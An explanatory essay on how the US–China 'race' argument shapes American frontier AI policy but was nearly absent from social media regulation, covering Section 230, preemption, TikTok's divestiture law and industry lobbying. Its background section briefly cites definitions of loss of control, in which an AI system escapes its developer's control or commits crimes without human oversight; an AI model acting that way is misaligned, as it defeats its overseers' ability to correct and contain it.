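# The US–China race argument in AI governance and its near absence from social media regulation

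## Background on two technologies and two regulatory debates

American politicians have debated how to regulate social media since about 2016, and how to regulate the most capable AI systems since about 2022. China comes up throughout the AI debate, with officials, company executives and some legislators warning that rules that slow American developers would give Chinese developers the lead. The social media debate went on for years with hardly any mention of a rival, and China entered it mainly through one app, TikTok. The two debates share many companies, committees and legal tools.

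### Platforms

A platform is a service such as Facebook, YouTube or TikTok that hosts and ranks what its users post. Congress defined a platform in a 2023 law as a site where people can open accounts and create content that others can view, and whose main purpose is interaction with that content. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) reproduces this definition. It leaves out ranking, the software's choice of what each person sees first, although much of the criticism of platforms is about ranking.

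Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025) surveyed 5,022 American adults in the first half of 2025 and found that 84% used YouTube, 71% Facebook, half Instagram and 37% TikTok, up from 21% for TikTok in 2021. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns YouTube, and Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The Chinese company ByteDance built TikTok. Until TikTok's rise, then, Americans' worries about social media were about American companies.

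Concerns about social media varied. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research office, lists the spread of objectionable content, the platforms' power to restrict what people say, and harm to minors. The first two conflict. According to *Social Media*, the office's overview of moderation practices, some members of Congress have proposed bills to make platforms remove more content, and others have proposed bills to stop them removing certain content. In *The AI backlash needs a plan*, the technology journalist Casey Newton (2026) attributes much of Congress's failure to legislators never having settled what "safe" social media would be. Congress treated push notifications, personalised feeds, harassment, the sale of personal data, scam advertisements and a president's right to keep an account as one subject, although each needed a separate answer.

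### Frontier AI

"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and to the companies that build them. Unlike software built for one job, a general-purpose model can write text, produce computer code and operate a computer. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers train these models on very large amounts of data instead of writing rules for them to follow. Each time a model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts its "weights", the strengths of the connections inside it, until its outputs improve. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which limits how many companies can do it.

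Laws need a more precise definition of a frontier model than "most capable". *California SB 53* (2025) defines one as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Because computing gets cheaper and methods change, the act also requires a state department to review the definitions every year.

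OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the leading American models. Bengio and colleagues' examples of language systems include models from these three companies and from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

Bengio and colleagues sort the harms into three groups. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from fabricated information to loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks include job losses and the erosion of people's capacity to think and choose for themselves. California's legislators concentrated on the most extreme harms in SB 53. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The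 incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

None of that has a counterpart in the social media debate. The two debates overlap on one issue, the effect on lonely or young users. "AI companion" apps have tens of millions of users, and Bengio and colleagues report that a small share of them show increased loneliness and less contact with other people.

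### How the United States makes technology law

Congress can pass laws that apply nationwide. The president can sign or veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Federal agencies write detailed rules within the powers that these laws give them. States can legislate where Congress has left them room, and judges strike down laws that conflict with the Constitution and state laws that conflict with federal ones.

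Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law, and its reach depends on how Congress drafts the federal law. Congress can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which forbids them. Duke University's *Understanding Federal Preemption* (2022) cites the privacy rules for medical records as an example of a floor and the federal law on cigarette labels as an example of a ceiling. Even without an explicit clause, federal law can preempt state law when a company cannot obey both, when the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose, or when federal rules already cover the whole subject.

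In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed a century of new technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food, and found that when Congress preempted state laws, it typically replaced them with a federal rule. The replacement can be much weaker. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the requirement took effect, President Obama signed a law that barred state labelling rules and substituted a far milder federal standard. A company facing strict state laws may prefer a mild federal standard that states cannot exceed to no federal law at all, which partly explains why an industry that dislikes regulation sometimes asks Congress for it.

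Section 230, which Congress enacted in 1996, has given platforms a partial ceiling of this kind for thirty years. It protects online services from most liability for what their users post. One part stops courts from treating a service as the publisher of someone else's content, another protects a service that removes material in good faith, and a third bars liability under any state law inconsistent with the rest. In one of two cases described by the Congressional Research Service, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 preempted a Texas requirement that platforms filter harmful material away from minors, because a platform's liability would have depended on how well it screened other people's posts. In the other, a trial court rejected the same objection to an Arkansas law, partly because the law covered things like designs that make an account hard to delete, which have nothing to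 do with editing posts. Congress has written no such statute for AI developers. Section 230 fits them awkwardly because it protects a service from liability for content that somebody else provided, and a chatbot's answer is text that the company's own model composed.

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, is the other major obstacle to platform laws. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that a platform's choices about which views to carry can be protected expression. If a law singles out speech for its content, judges presume it unconstitutional, and the government must show that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Rules on design or plain factual disclosure are more likely to survive a challenge. States have passed laws of all these kinds, many to protect children, and platforms' trade groups have challenged many of them in court.

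Export controls are government limits on sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or persons. The Commerce Department keeps the main list for commercial technology, and a company must get a licence before shipping a listed item to a restricted destination. Sharing controlled know-how with a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. The department can add an item to the list without a new vote in Congress, so export controls are far faster to change than legislation.

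### Two chronologies

| Year | Social media | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Congress enacts Section 230 | |
| 2016 | Russian operatives use platforms to influence the US presidential election | |
| 2017 | | China's government publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 |
| 2018 | The Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data breaks; Mark Zuckerberg testifies to Congress | |
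| 2022 | States begin to pass child-safety laws for online services | The Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced chips to China (October); OpenAI releases ChatGPT (November) |
| 2024 | Congress orders ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose the US market | |
| 2025 | Congress requires platforms to take down intimate images posted without consent | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan (July); California enacts SB 53 (September) |
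| 2026 | Juries find against platforms over addictive design | Democrats win both chambers of Congress (November) |

Social media had been an American industry with an American legal shield for decades before Congress passed a law about a Chinese-owned platform. In AI, China was already seen as a rival before ChatGPT appeared. China's AI plan was five years old by then, and the Commerce Department had announced the chip controls less than eight weeks earlier. By the time most Americans had used a chatbot, their government was already trying to keep the hardware behind it from China. The 2025 US plan included the phrase *Winning the Race* in its title.

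Newton writes that after four years of hearings, a whistleblower's documents and a 450-page antitrust report, the country got a TikTok ban that nobody enforced, but no general privacy law and no reform of Section 230. This slightly understates what Congress did, since it passed the 2025 law on intimate images, and by August 2026 the Senate had approved one children's bill and the House another. But he is right that most of the pressure on companies came from juries and state attorneys general. Juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico accepted that addictive design can cause harm, an argument that gets around Section 230, and state attorneys general won a settlement of roughly $17 billion from Meta.

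AI legislation has also started in the states, but the federal government has tried harder to stop it. In July 2025 the Senate defeated an attempt to restrict states from regulating AI. In March 2026 President Trump asked Congress for a federal framework that would override state AI laws, which Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) considered unlikely to succeed.

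The November 2026 elections changed who will answer that request. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, with at least 54 seats in the Senate. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports an Associated Press estimate that they will have about 255 in the House. They will chair the committees and hold subpoena power. But they will be well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so any federal AI law still needs Trump's signature or a large number of Republican votes. Newton cites one prediction that a bill on frontier models will pass in the first months of 2027 and that Trump might even sign it.

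It is less clear how far voters asked for this. Hendrix (2026), in *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, observes that AI was rarely the main issue in campaigns. The poll question also combined AI with data centers, which many communities oppose for local reasons, so the result is weak evidence of what people want done about frontier models.

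### The same companies and the same legislators

Several of the companies both run social media platforms and develop AI models. Alphabet runs YouTube and builds the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also develops AI models. Elon Musk controls both X and the developer of the Grok models, and ByteDance makes a family of models called Doubao.

Some of the same legislators are involved in both debates. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court* (2026) reports that the Senate Commerce Committee took testimony in March 2026 on whether to change Section 230. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, was at the time a leader of the drive to remove state AI laws, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous for public*. Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposed federal AI framework also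 covers children's protections and platform liability, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

Yet China plays a very different role in the two debates. Meta has opposed AI regulation partly through a group it funds, the American Edge Project, which paid for advertisements calling such rules "pro-China legislation", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion piece hostile to the companies. Platform companies had tried a similar warning against social media regulation, with little success. When Congress did act against a Chinese rival, TikTok, it was concerned with the app's ownership, and the law did not regulate Facebook or YouTube. A senator who proposes a safety rule for frontier models can expect to hear early on that it would help Beijing, an objection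 senators seldom had to answer when they wanted to change how Instagram treats teenagers.

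## What counts as a race argument

Many people who bring up China in a debate about technology are not making a race argument. A senator may worry that a Chinese company spies on Americans and have no opinion on whether safety rules slow American developers down. The race frame is a narrower claim: a rival state is competing for the same technological lead, so any domestic delay helps the rival. (A "frame" is a way of presenting an issue that suggests what to do about it.) The claim depends on four conditions:

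1. There is a named rival.
2. The rival wants the same thing.
3. The value of having it depends on who is ahead.
4. Delay at home costs some or all of the lead.

### Testing the conditions

In the American AI debate, the rival is almost always China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who said at a hearing, "We are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence."

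The shared goal is harder to establish. A passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) states, "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," and argues that the real race is mostly between American companies. Their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable people at most mental tasks. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* cites a Chinese expert who describes hundreds of smaller Chinese companies competing to release models with immediate economic uses. If that is typical, much of the AI competition in China is for something other than AGI. But someone who thinks the prize is world market share could accept all of this and still see a race.

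The third condition separates a race from ordinary progress such as vaccine development, where a country that finishes second can still vaccinate its people. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen points out that the word "race" suggests a finish line, a loser and perhaps a decisive edge for the winner. The race to build an atomic bomb fit this description during the Second World War, when a German or Japanese bomb would have changed the outcome. Roggeveen is less sure that coming second mattered so much in the Cold War. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) describes the AI contest as having "no clear prize or finish line".

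Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, thinks the condition holds for the United States and China, which are fighting for global dominance, but not for other countries, which can rely on freely available models that catch up with the frontier within months. This is also a problem for the first half of the claim, because if followers catch up that quickly, it isn't obvious how either leader could keep a winning position.

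Arguments about regulation depend mostly on the fourth condition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also quotes a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". You can't tell from either remark whether to vote for a particular rule. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added the missing step when he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

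A writer can accept the competition and reject that step. Shen and Kessler (2024), in *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race*, write about "winning" throughout, yet they want Congress to pass guardrails for AI. They argue that predictable law is one of America's main advantages over China, whose government wiped $1.1 trillion off the value of its own technology companies in a crackdown that began in 2020. In their view, a good rule does little or no harm to America's position in the race and may improve it.

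Researchers who count frames in news coverage use a looser definition. *RheFrameDetect* (2021) presents software that looks for any mention of competition between two or more actors in AI. One of its positive examples is a sentence about the Chinese company iFlyTek beating Facebook and IBM in speech-processing contests. This definition is reasonable for measuring how often journalists describe AI as a competition, but the iFlyTek sentence gives no reason to oppose a law.

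A race argument can also meet all four conditions and still rest on false premises. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) already discussed race rhetoric as a subject in itself, while accepting that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy, including China's announced ambitions.

### Threats, champions and values

The threat frame is the claim that a hostile state can use a technology to do harm, so the technology should be restricted or defended. It doesn't assume that states are competing for the same goal or that one of them can win. For example, a state that steals medical records does the same damage whether its own technology is ahead or behind.

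The champion frame is the claim that large domestic companies are national assets, and that regulating them or breaking them up would weaken them against foreign companies. An Associated Press photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which read "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies." The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023), a critical account of such arguments, reproduces the note. Zuckerberg also warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make Americans "fall behind Chinese competitors", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

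The warning about facial recognition is a race argument because the rule would slow a technology. The note about breaking up Facebook concerns the size of a company, and a split might not have delayed any technology, so the two claims have different weaknesses. President Biden's 2021 order on competition, which the AI Now Institute cites as a rebuttal, said that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home, from "firms small and large". Someone who believes in a race with China could agree, on the grounds that several companies will develop technology faster than one.

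The values frame is the claim that a country's technology carries its values abroad. Politicians often combine it with the race frame, but *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) separates the two. In the view Drexel calls "breakaway dominance", a country with a decisive lead will spread its values automatically, so it only has to move fast. In the "encoded values" view, designers put values into a product, and a government has to decide which ones it wants and promote them. China does this openly by requiring AI systems to "uphold core socialist values". If so, a country could win the race with products that don't spread its values. Drexel suspects that this is already partly true of America, since some of its AI helps people make deepfakes and manipulate voters.

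Drexel's own example of the internet raises a difficulty for the values frame. American engineers built it to resist central control, but the Chinese government turned it into a tool of censorship. Drexel concludes that values need active protection, though a sceptic could equally conclude that a technology tends to lose its builders' values when other countries adopt it.

| Frame | What it implies for domestic companies | What would defeat it |
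|---|---|---|
| Race | Remove rules that slow them down | The rival wants something else, or the rule costs little time |
| Threat | Make them secure their products, turn away some customers or cut foreign ties | The hostile state lacks the access or the means to do harm |
| Champion | Leave them large and whole | Smaller companies would serve the country as well |
| Values | Promote products that fit the country's values and restrict those that don't | Foreign users can adopt the technology and discard the values |

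The race and threat frames conflict most sharply in practice. Suppose an American developer has trained a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. An official focused on the race wants it released quickly so that American companies can build on it. An official focused on threats wants to know whether Chinese spies could steal the weights, and may want to delay the release until the developer has better security. Both can say they are acting because of China. A politician who is "tough on China" may therefore want either to free AI companies or to restrict them.

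The values frame can also lead to restrictions. Drexel wants the United States to stop its companies from strengthening China's AI industry in sensitive fields such as biotechnology, something they now do with little oversight.

### Securitisation

Security arguments can gain political force through securitisation, the process by which an issue is accepted as a matter of security and so becomes open to exceptional measures. The idea comes from the "Copenhagen School" of international relations. Its standard statement is *Security* by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998), who treat security as a particular type of politics that can apply to many issues. They looked for securitisation in five sectors: military, environmental, economic, societal and political (Critical Legal Thinking, *Key Concept*, 2025).

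Securitisation theory studies what happens when people call something a danger, rather than whether it is one. It borrows from philosophy the idea of a speech act, an utterance that does something as well as describing something. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes the 1998 book's comparisons with betting, making a promise and naming a ship. A speaker who presents an issue as a matter of survival is trying to move it out of normal politics, where people bargain and vote, so that leaders may do things the public would not usually tolerate.

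*'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq and colleagues, 2015) lists five parts of the process: a speaker, a threat, something under threat, an audience that has to agree, and a policy that follows from the agreement. A 2024 recommendation quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) shows how these apply to AI. The speaker was the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and Congress was the audience. The threat was China, and America's technological lead was under threat. The commission recommended an exceptional measure, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, named after the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb.

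Companies that use the race frame against regulation fit the theory less well, because they usually want the state to refrain from using its ordinary powers, whereas the theory's classic speaker wants it to have extra ones.

According to the 1998 book, an issue is securitised "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". One of the main criticisms of the theory is that, as Balzacq and colleagues explain, the book says little about who the audience is or how an observer can tell that it has accepted. Some researchers look for a change in policy, but policies change by degrees and nobody has settled how much change is enough. Different audiences may also disagree. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public of the case for invading Iraq but won the vote in Parliament, and the invasion went ahead.

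This criticism matters for AI because senators of both parties talk about beating China, which looks like acceptance, yet in July 2025 the Senate defeated the attempt to restrict state AI laws. Balzacq and colleagues suggest looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose agreement lets somebody act. Congress is the enabling audience for a statute overriding state laws, while for a new export control it can be a handful of officials at the Commerce Department. The same warning about China can therefore succeed with one audience and fail with another without anyone changing their mind.

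### Sorting hard cases

A useful test is whether the argument would still hold if the foreign country had fallen hopelessly behind. If it would, it belongs to the threat frame and is not a race argument. The case against TikTok would still hold, because legislators feared that the Chinese government could use the app's owner to collect Americans' data or influence what they watched, and better American apps would not have removed that fear. The case against the Russian troll accounts of 2016 also belongs to the threat frame. Russia had no rival to Facebook that Americans might have adopted, and people who worried about the trolls wanted Facebook to police its service more, which is a demand to restrain an American company.

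American protests against European platform rules also use the champion frame, but against a foreign regulator. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content, and its Digital Markets Act limits how the most powerful "gatekeeper" companies can use their position. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries with digital taxes or rules of this kind, complaining that they discriminated against American companies and spared Chinese ones. The complaint about China was factually weak, because ByteDance is a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act and TikTok is subject to the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act.

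US officials also use the values frame when they call the European rules censorship. When the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, American officials denounced the fine as an attack on American platforms. Later that month, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. The fine was for misleading verification badges, poor records of advertisements and obstacles to researchers, so it is a poor example of Europe suppressing American speech. The American critics object to unfair treatment and restrictions on speech but say little about lost time, and Europe is not about to overtake American platforms, so these objections are not race arguments.

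Zuckerberg's defence of Libra in October 2019 combined a race argument with claims about values and national champions. Libra was a planned digital payments system, backed by a reserve of cash and similar assets, which Facebook had helped to found with other companies and non-profits. *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg* (2019), written for a House committee, warned that China would launch something similar within months and that without innovation America's "financial leadership is not guaranteed". This warning has all the parts of a race argument. The testimony also made a values claim, that Libra would extend American democratic values around the world, and a champions claim, that the internet sector employed six million Americans and made up 10.1% of the economy.

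In the same testimony, Zuckerberg promised that Facebook would not help launch Libra anywhere until US regulators approved. He may have had no choice politically, but the promise undercut the warning, because a company that can wait indefinitely for permission is not acting as if a delay of a few months matters.

The committee was mostly unmoved by the China defence, which "failed to persuade many politicians", according to a report carried by the NZ Herald. Representative Sylvia Garcia did not want to be "sidetracked" by what China and Russia were doing, according to an article republished by her office. Another Democrat, Bill Foster, saw some legitimate concern. Roberts (2019), in *Facebook’s Crypto Dreams Hang by a Thread After Zuckerberg Hearing*, judged that the launch, which Facebook had planned for early 2020, would now come in 2021 "or never", and it never happened. In securitisation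 theory, Zuckerberg's argument counts as a securitising move that its audience rejected.

Chip export controls fit both the race and threat frames, and the reason for a control affects how far it should reach. Officials who want to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons and surveillance systems could in principle allow sales to a harmless civilian laboratory, but those who want to preserve a lead have reason to block them, because the laboratory's success narrows the gap. A race argument for the controls also favours restricting some domestic companies, since American chipmakers lose sales for the sake of American AI developers. In August 2026 Zuckerberg endorsed "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

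Opponents of the controls also make a race argument. Transformer reports that the chipmaker Nvidia says America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world, and that David Sacks, while White House AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. Both are talking about diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or to other countries, rather than about inventing it first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants tighter controls because he fears what China could do if it built powerful AI first. Amodei would see a shipment of advanced chips to a Chinese company as helping China catch up, while Sacks would see it as keeping a customer who might otherwise have bought Chinese chips.

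## Where rivalry with China entered social media policy

Rivalry with China was always present to some degree in the debate over social media. The platform companies that invoked it mostly presented themselves as American champions against China, while Congress acted against TikTok on the grounds that the app was a threat. Hardly anyone argued that regulating social media would slow America down in a race.

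### Zuckerberg's warnings

In April 2018, senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on 87 million Facebook users. According to Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points*, China came up when Senator Orrin Hatch asked what legal changes might prevent a repeat. Zuckerberg offered three principles. The last was to leave room for innovation, and he gave his warning about facial recognition as the example. Later, Senator Dan Sullivan asked whether Zuckerberg could have started Facebook from a dorm room in China. Zuckerberg replied that China had some very strong internet companies, then called them a "strategic and competitive threat".

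Zuckerberg did not use the line in his notes about a break-up strengthening Chinese companies. Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018) describes it as an answer he had ready in case someone asked. The obvious reply would have been that the two countries' platforms seldom competed, because China's government blocked Facebook and, as Quartz observed, most Chinese internet giants had not expanded meaningfully abroad. Quartz also warned that this could soon change, and it did with TikTok.

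Zuckerberg made the argument openly that July, in an interview with the technology site Recode. Firstpost reports that he said Chinese companies would take the place of American ones if the United States decided to "clip the wings" of its technology companies. They "do not share the values that we have", he added, and would be less willing to help the government against terrorism or election interference. He also said that Facebook's American revenue would barely cover its costs and that its profit margin came from the rest of the world. This last point is the most substantial part of his case, because a company that earns its profits in India or Brazil can lose them to a Chinese competitor even if no American switches. But he did not explain why Instagram and WhatsApp would do worse in those countries as separate companies.

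Other executives raised competition with China too. According to the AI Now Institute, Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, said in 2019 that people also worried about the power of Chinese companies and realised that those companies "are not going to be broken up". In July 2020 the heads of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google appeared before a House antitrust subcommittee. *Big Tech is likely to defend its dominance* (McGregor, 2020) previewed their opening statements. Zuckerberg wrote that China was building an internet based on "very different ideas" and exporting it. The others were less explicit. Google's Sundar Pichai wrote of America's "competitive technological edge", while Jeff Bezos and Tim Cook mentioned Alibaba and Huawei as competitors.

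McGregor thought the executives might find a receptive audience, since both parties distrusted Beijing and Congress was already considering a ban on TikTok. But the subcommittee's Democratic majority was not receptive, and that October it recommended separating the companies' dominant platforms from their other businesses.

### The 2021 antitrust bills

In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved six antitrust bills, four of which covered the largest platforms. Those four would have stopped a platform from favouring its own products, buying likely competitors or owning businesses that gave it a conflict of interest, and would have made it easier for users to move to another service.

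The companies' trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, responded with a paper on national security. According to the AI Now Institute's summary, the association objected that platforms would have to share data and connect their systems with other organisations, including foreign ones. This is a threat argument, and a reasonable one, because a law that forces a company to open its systems has to specify who may connect. The association also objected that limits on mergers would bind American companies but not their foreign rivals, which is a champion argument.

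On 15 September twelve former security officials, including former defence secretary Leon Panetta and former director of national intelligence Dan Coats, made a similar case in a letter to the House leaders. According to Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021), they wrote that China was creating "national champion" companies in its effort to become the world's leading innovator. They argued that breaking up American companies without also targeting Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba could therefore harm innovation that America needed to keep its lead. They asked Congress to study the security implications before going further.

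The best argument against breaking up large companies was that they can pay for research and computer security that smaller ones can't afford. According to Competition Policy International, Coats also thought their size helped make them valuable partners against foreign cyberattacks. The EFF, a digital-rights group, replied that a company that dominates its market has little reason to innovate. David Cicilline, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, told Axios that weak competition itself threatened national security because it had reduced innovation. Neither side showed how a break-up would affect research spending, so legislators had to rely on general theories of innovation.

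The letter also failed to mention that China was cracking down on its own technology companies. The former telecoms regulator Tom Wheeler raised this point too, according to News Media Alliance's *Intelligence Officials Express Concern Over Big Tech Breakup*. That week the Financial Times had reported that Chinese regulators wanted to break up the payments app Alipay, which cast doubt on Sandberg's prediction. The signatories also had ties to the industry. The AI Now Institute cites a Politico investigation that linked all twelve to organisations that technology companies funded or worked with. Coats had just helped to write a paper on the bills' security risks at his law firm. None of this makes the argument false, but the letter's force depended on readers taking it as the independent judgment of security professionals.

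Seven months later, former officials published a second letter that again asked for a security review, this time with Russia as the adversary. The *Open Letter from Former Defense, Intelligence, Homeland Security, and Cyber Officials* (2022), published after Russia invaded Ukraine, opened with disinformation and cyberattacks and praised American platforms for showing the world Russian atrocities.

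The House never voted on the four platform bills. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved its version of the bill against self-favouring by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022, but the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, did not bring it to the floor. The platform bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. Two smaller bills from the House package, on merger fees and on where states can bring antitrust cases, became law in December 2022.

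The companies got most of what they wanted, but it is hard to attribute much of that to the China argument. The Senate committee's vote came four months after the first letter and had support from both parties. The industry group TechNet praised Senator Dianne Feinstein of California for raising national security concerns, but she then voted for the bill. Companies also told senators that the bill would damage popular products, and some Democrats feared that it would make moderating content harder. The security argument may have given hesitant senators another reason to wait, but nobody has shown that it changed a decisive vote.

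In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's claim that Meta was a monopolist, partly because Chinese-owned TikTok had become such a strong competitor. This was an ordinary finding about competition and had nothing to do with national security.

### The American Edge Project

Facebook also paid others to make its case. The American Edge Project, formed in December 2019, is a non-profit group whose legal structure lets it buy advertisements without naming all its donors. A Washington Post report from May 2020, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *Facebook is quietly helping to set up a new pro-tech advocacy group*, describes Facebook as the main force behind it. A Facebook spokesman confirmed that the company was leading the effort and said that America "leads the world in technology". The group, however, would soon be warning that this lead was in danger.

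Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog critical of the companies, found in *Funding the Fight Against Antitrust* that a single $4 million donation had paid for the group's first months, and inferred that Facebook was the only funder. A person who works with the group later told CNBC that Facebook had given another $34 million (*Facebook was the main donor to a group that fought antitrust reforms*). An unidentified donor gave the group a further $47.5 million in the 2021–22 fiscal year, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*.

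Its first advertisement, in August 2020, said only that technology was "keeping America connected". The tone changed after the House committee approved the antitrust bills. The Tech Transparency Project describes a blog post that listed five ways the package would let China win, followed in August 2021 by a television advertisement, "Who Will Lead?" The advertisement warned that "overreaching bills will strengthen our adversaries" and showed the flags of China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. The watchdog pointed out that there was no evidence that regulating Facebook would help North Korea in any market.

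The group also paid the polling company Ipsos for five surveys, and its advisers cited a finding that 81% of voters thought it dangerous for America to fall behind other countries in technology. Voters who believe this may still want to break up Facebook. In another 2021 poll, which the watchdog cites, 59% of respondents supported breaking up the big technology companies.

The American Edge Project moved on to AI with few changes. Transformer counted more than 150 Facebook advertisements against AI regulation between February and June 2024, which cost between $150,000 and $190,000 and reached at least six million people. In May 2025 the group announced a television advertisement with a seven-figure budget. Axios (2025) quotes its claims that "America is in a race with China" and that whichever country dominated AI would "define the future". It also repeated the closing line of the 2021 advertisement,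 "We must protect our competitive edge". The "edge" had meant the strength of America's largest companies in 2021, but now it meant a technology, so the group no longer had to explain how Facebook's size related to a race with China.

### TikTok, from the 2020 orders to the 2024 law

When Zuckerberg made his argument in 2018, no Chinese platform had large numbers of American users. TikTok later did. American politicians treated it as a danger rather than as proof that America was losing a race in social media and needed to free its own platforms from rules.

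In August 2020 President Trump signed an order banning transactions with ByteDance under a 1977 emergency-powers law, on the grounds that apps from Chinese companies threatened national security. Two federal judges blocked the ban because the law exempts personal communications and material such as films and books. President Biden withdrew the order in June 2021.

The other order required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. It followed a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that can stop or undo foreign purchases of American companies. The committee had jurisdiction because ByteDance had bought Musical.ly, an app with many American users, in 2017 and merged it into TikTok. ByteDance challenged the order in court, then negotiated with the government for more than a year over a deal that would have let it keep the app. It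 offered to store Americans' data with the US company Oracle, let outsiders inspect TikTok's code and give the government a say over a separate American subsidiary. Officials concluded that they could not reliably check whether ByteDance was keeping such promises.

Congress acted next. In December 2022 it banned TikTok from federal employees' work devices, and in April 2024 it passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, sets out how the 2024 law works:

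1. The law covers any "foreign adversary controlled application". It names ByteDance and TikTok, so no official has to prove that they qualify.
2. Other companies may not help to "distribute, maintain, or update" such an app in the United States. This puts the burden on app stores and hosting companies, and users break no law by opening the app.
3. The ban does not apply after a "qualified divestiture", a sale that meets two conditions. The president must determine that a foreign adversary no longer controls the app, and that the sale rules out any "operational relationship" between the American business and its former owner. The second condition specifically covers cooperation on the recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data.
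4. A foreign stake of less than 20% does not count as control through ownership.

ByteDance had until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok, and the president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if a sale was well under way. Savage reports that companies that violate the law face civil fines of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum fine was around $850 billion, enough to deter even a company as large as Apple.

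### *TikTok v. Garland*

ByteDance and a group of TikTok creators argued that the law violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court upheld it on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline, with no justice dissenting.

The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech enough for the First Amendment to apply. If Congress had targeted the content of TikTok's videos, the law would have faced a very demanding test. The Court held that the data-protection reason had nothing to do with content, since the same videos could stay up under a new owner. It therefore used a middle-level test, which requires that a law serve an important government interest and not restrict substantially more speech than necessary.

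The government's interest was the security of Americans' data. The Court noted that Chinese law requires ByteDance to assist with intelligence work and lets the Chinese government access the company's private data. According to a passage quoted in *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (Ballou, 2026), Congress wanted to stop China from using its control of ByteDance to "capture the personal data" of American users. TikTok argued that many companies collect such data, but the Court answered that TikTok's scale and its exposure to a foreign adversary justified treating it differently.

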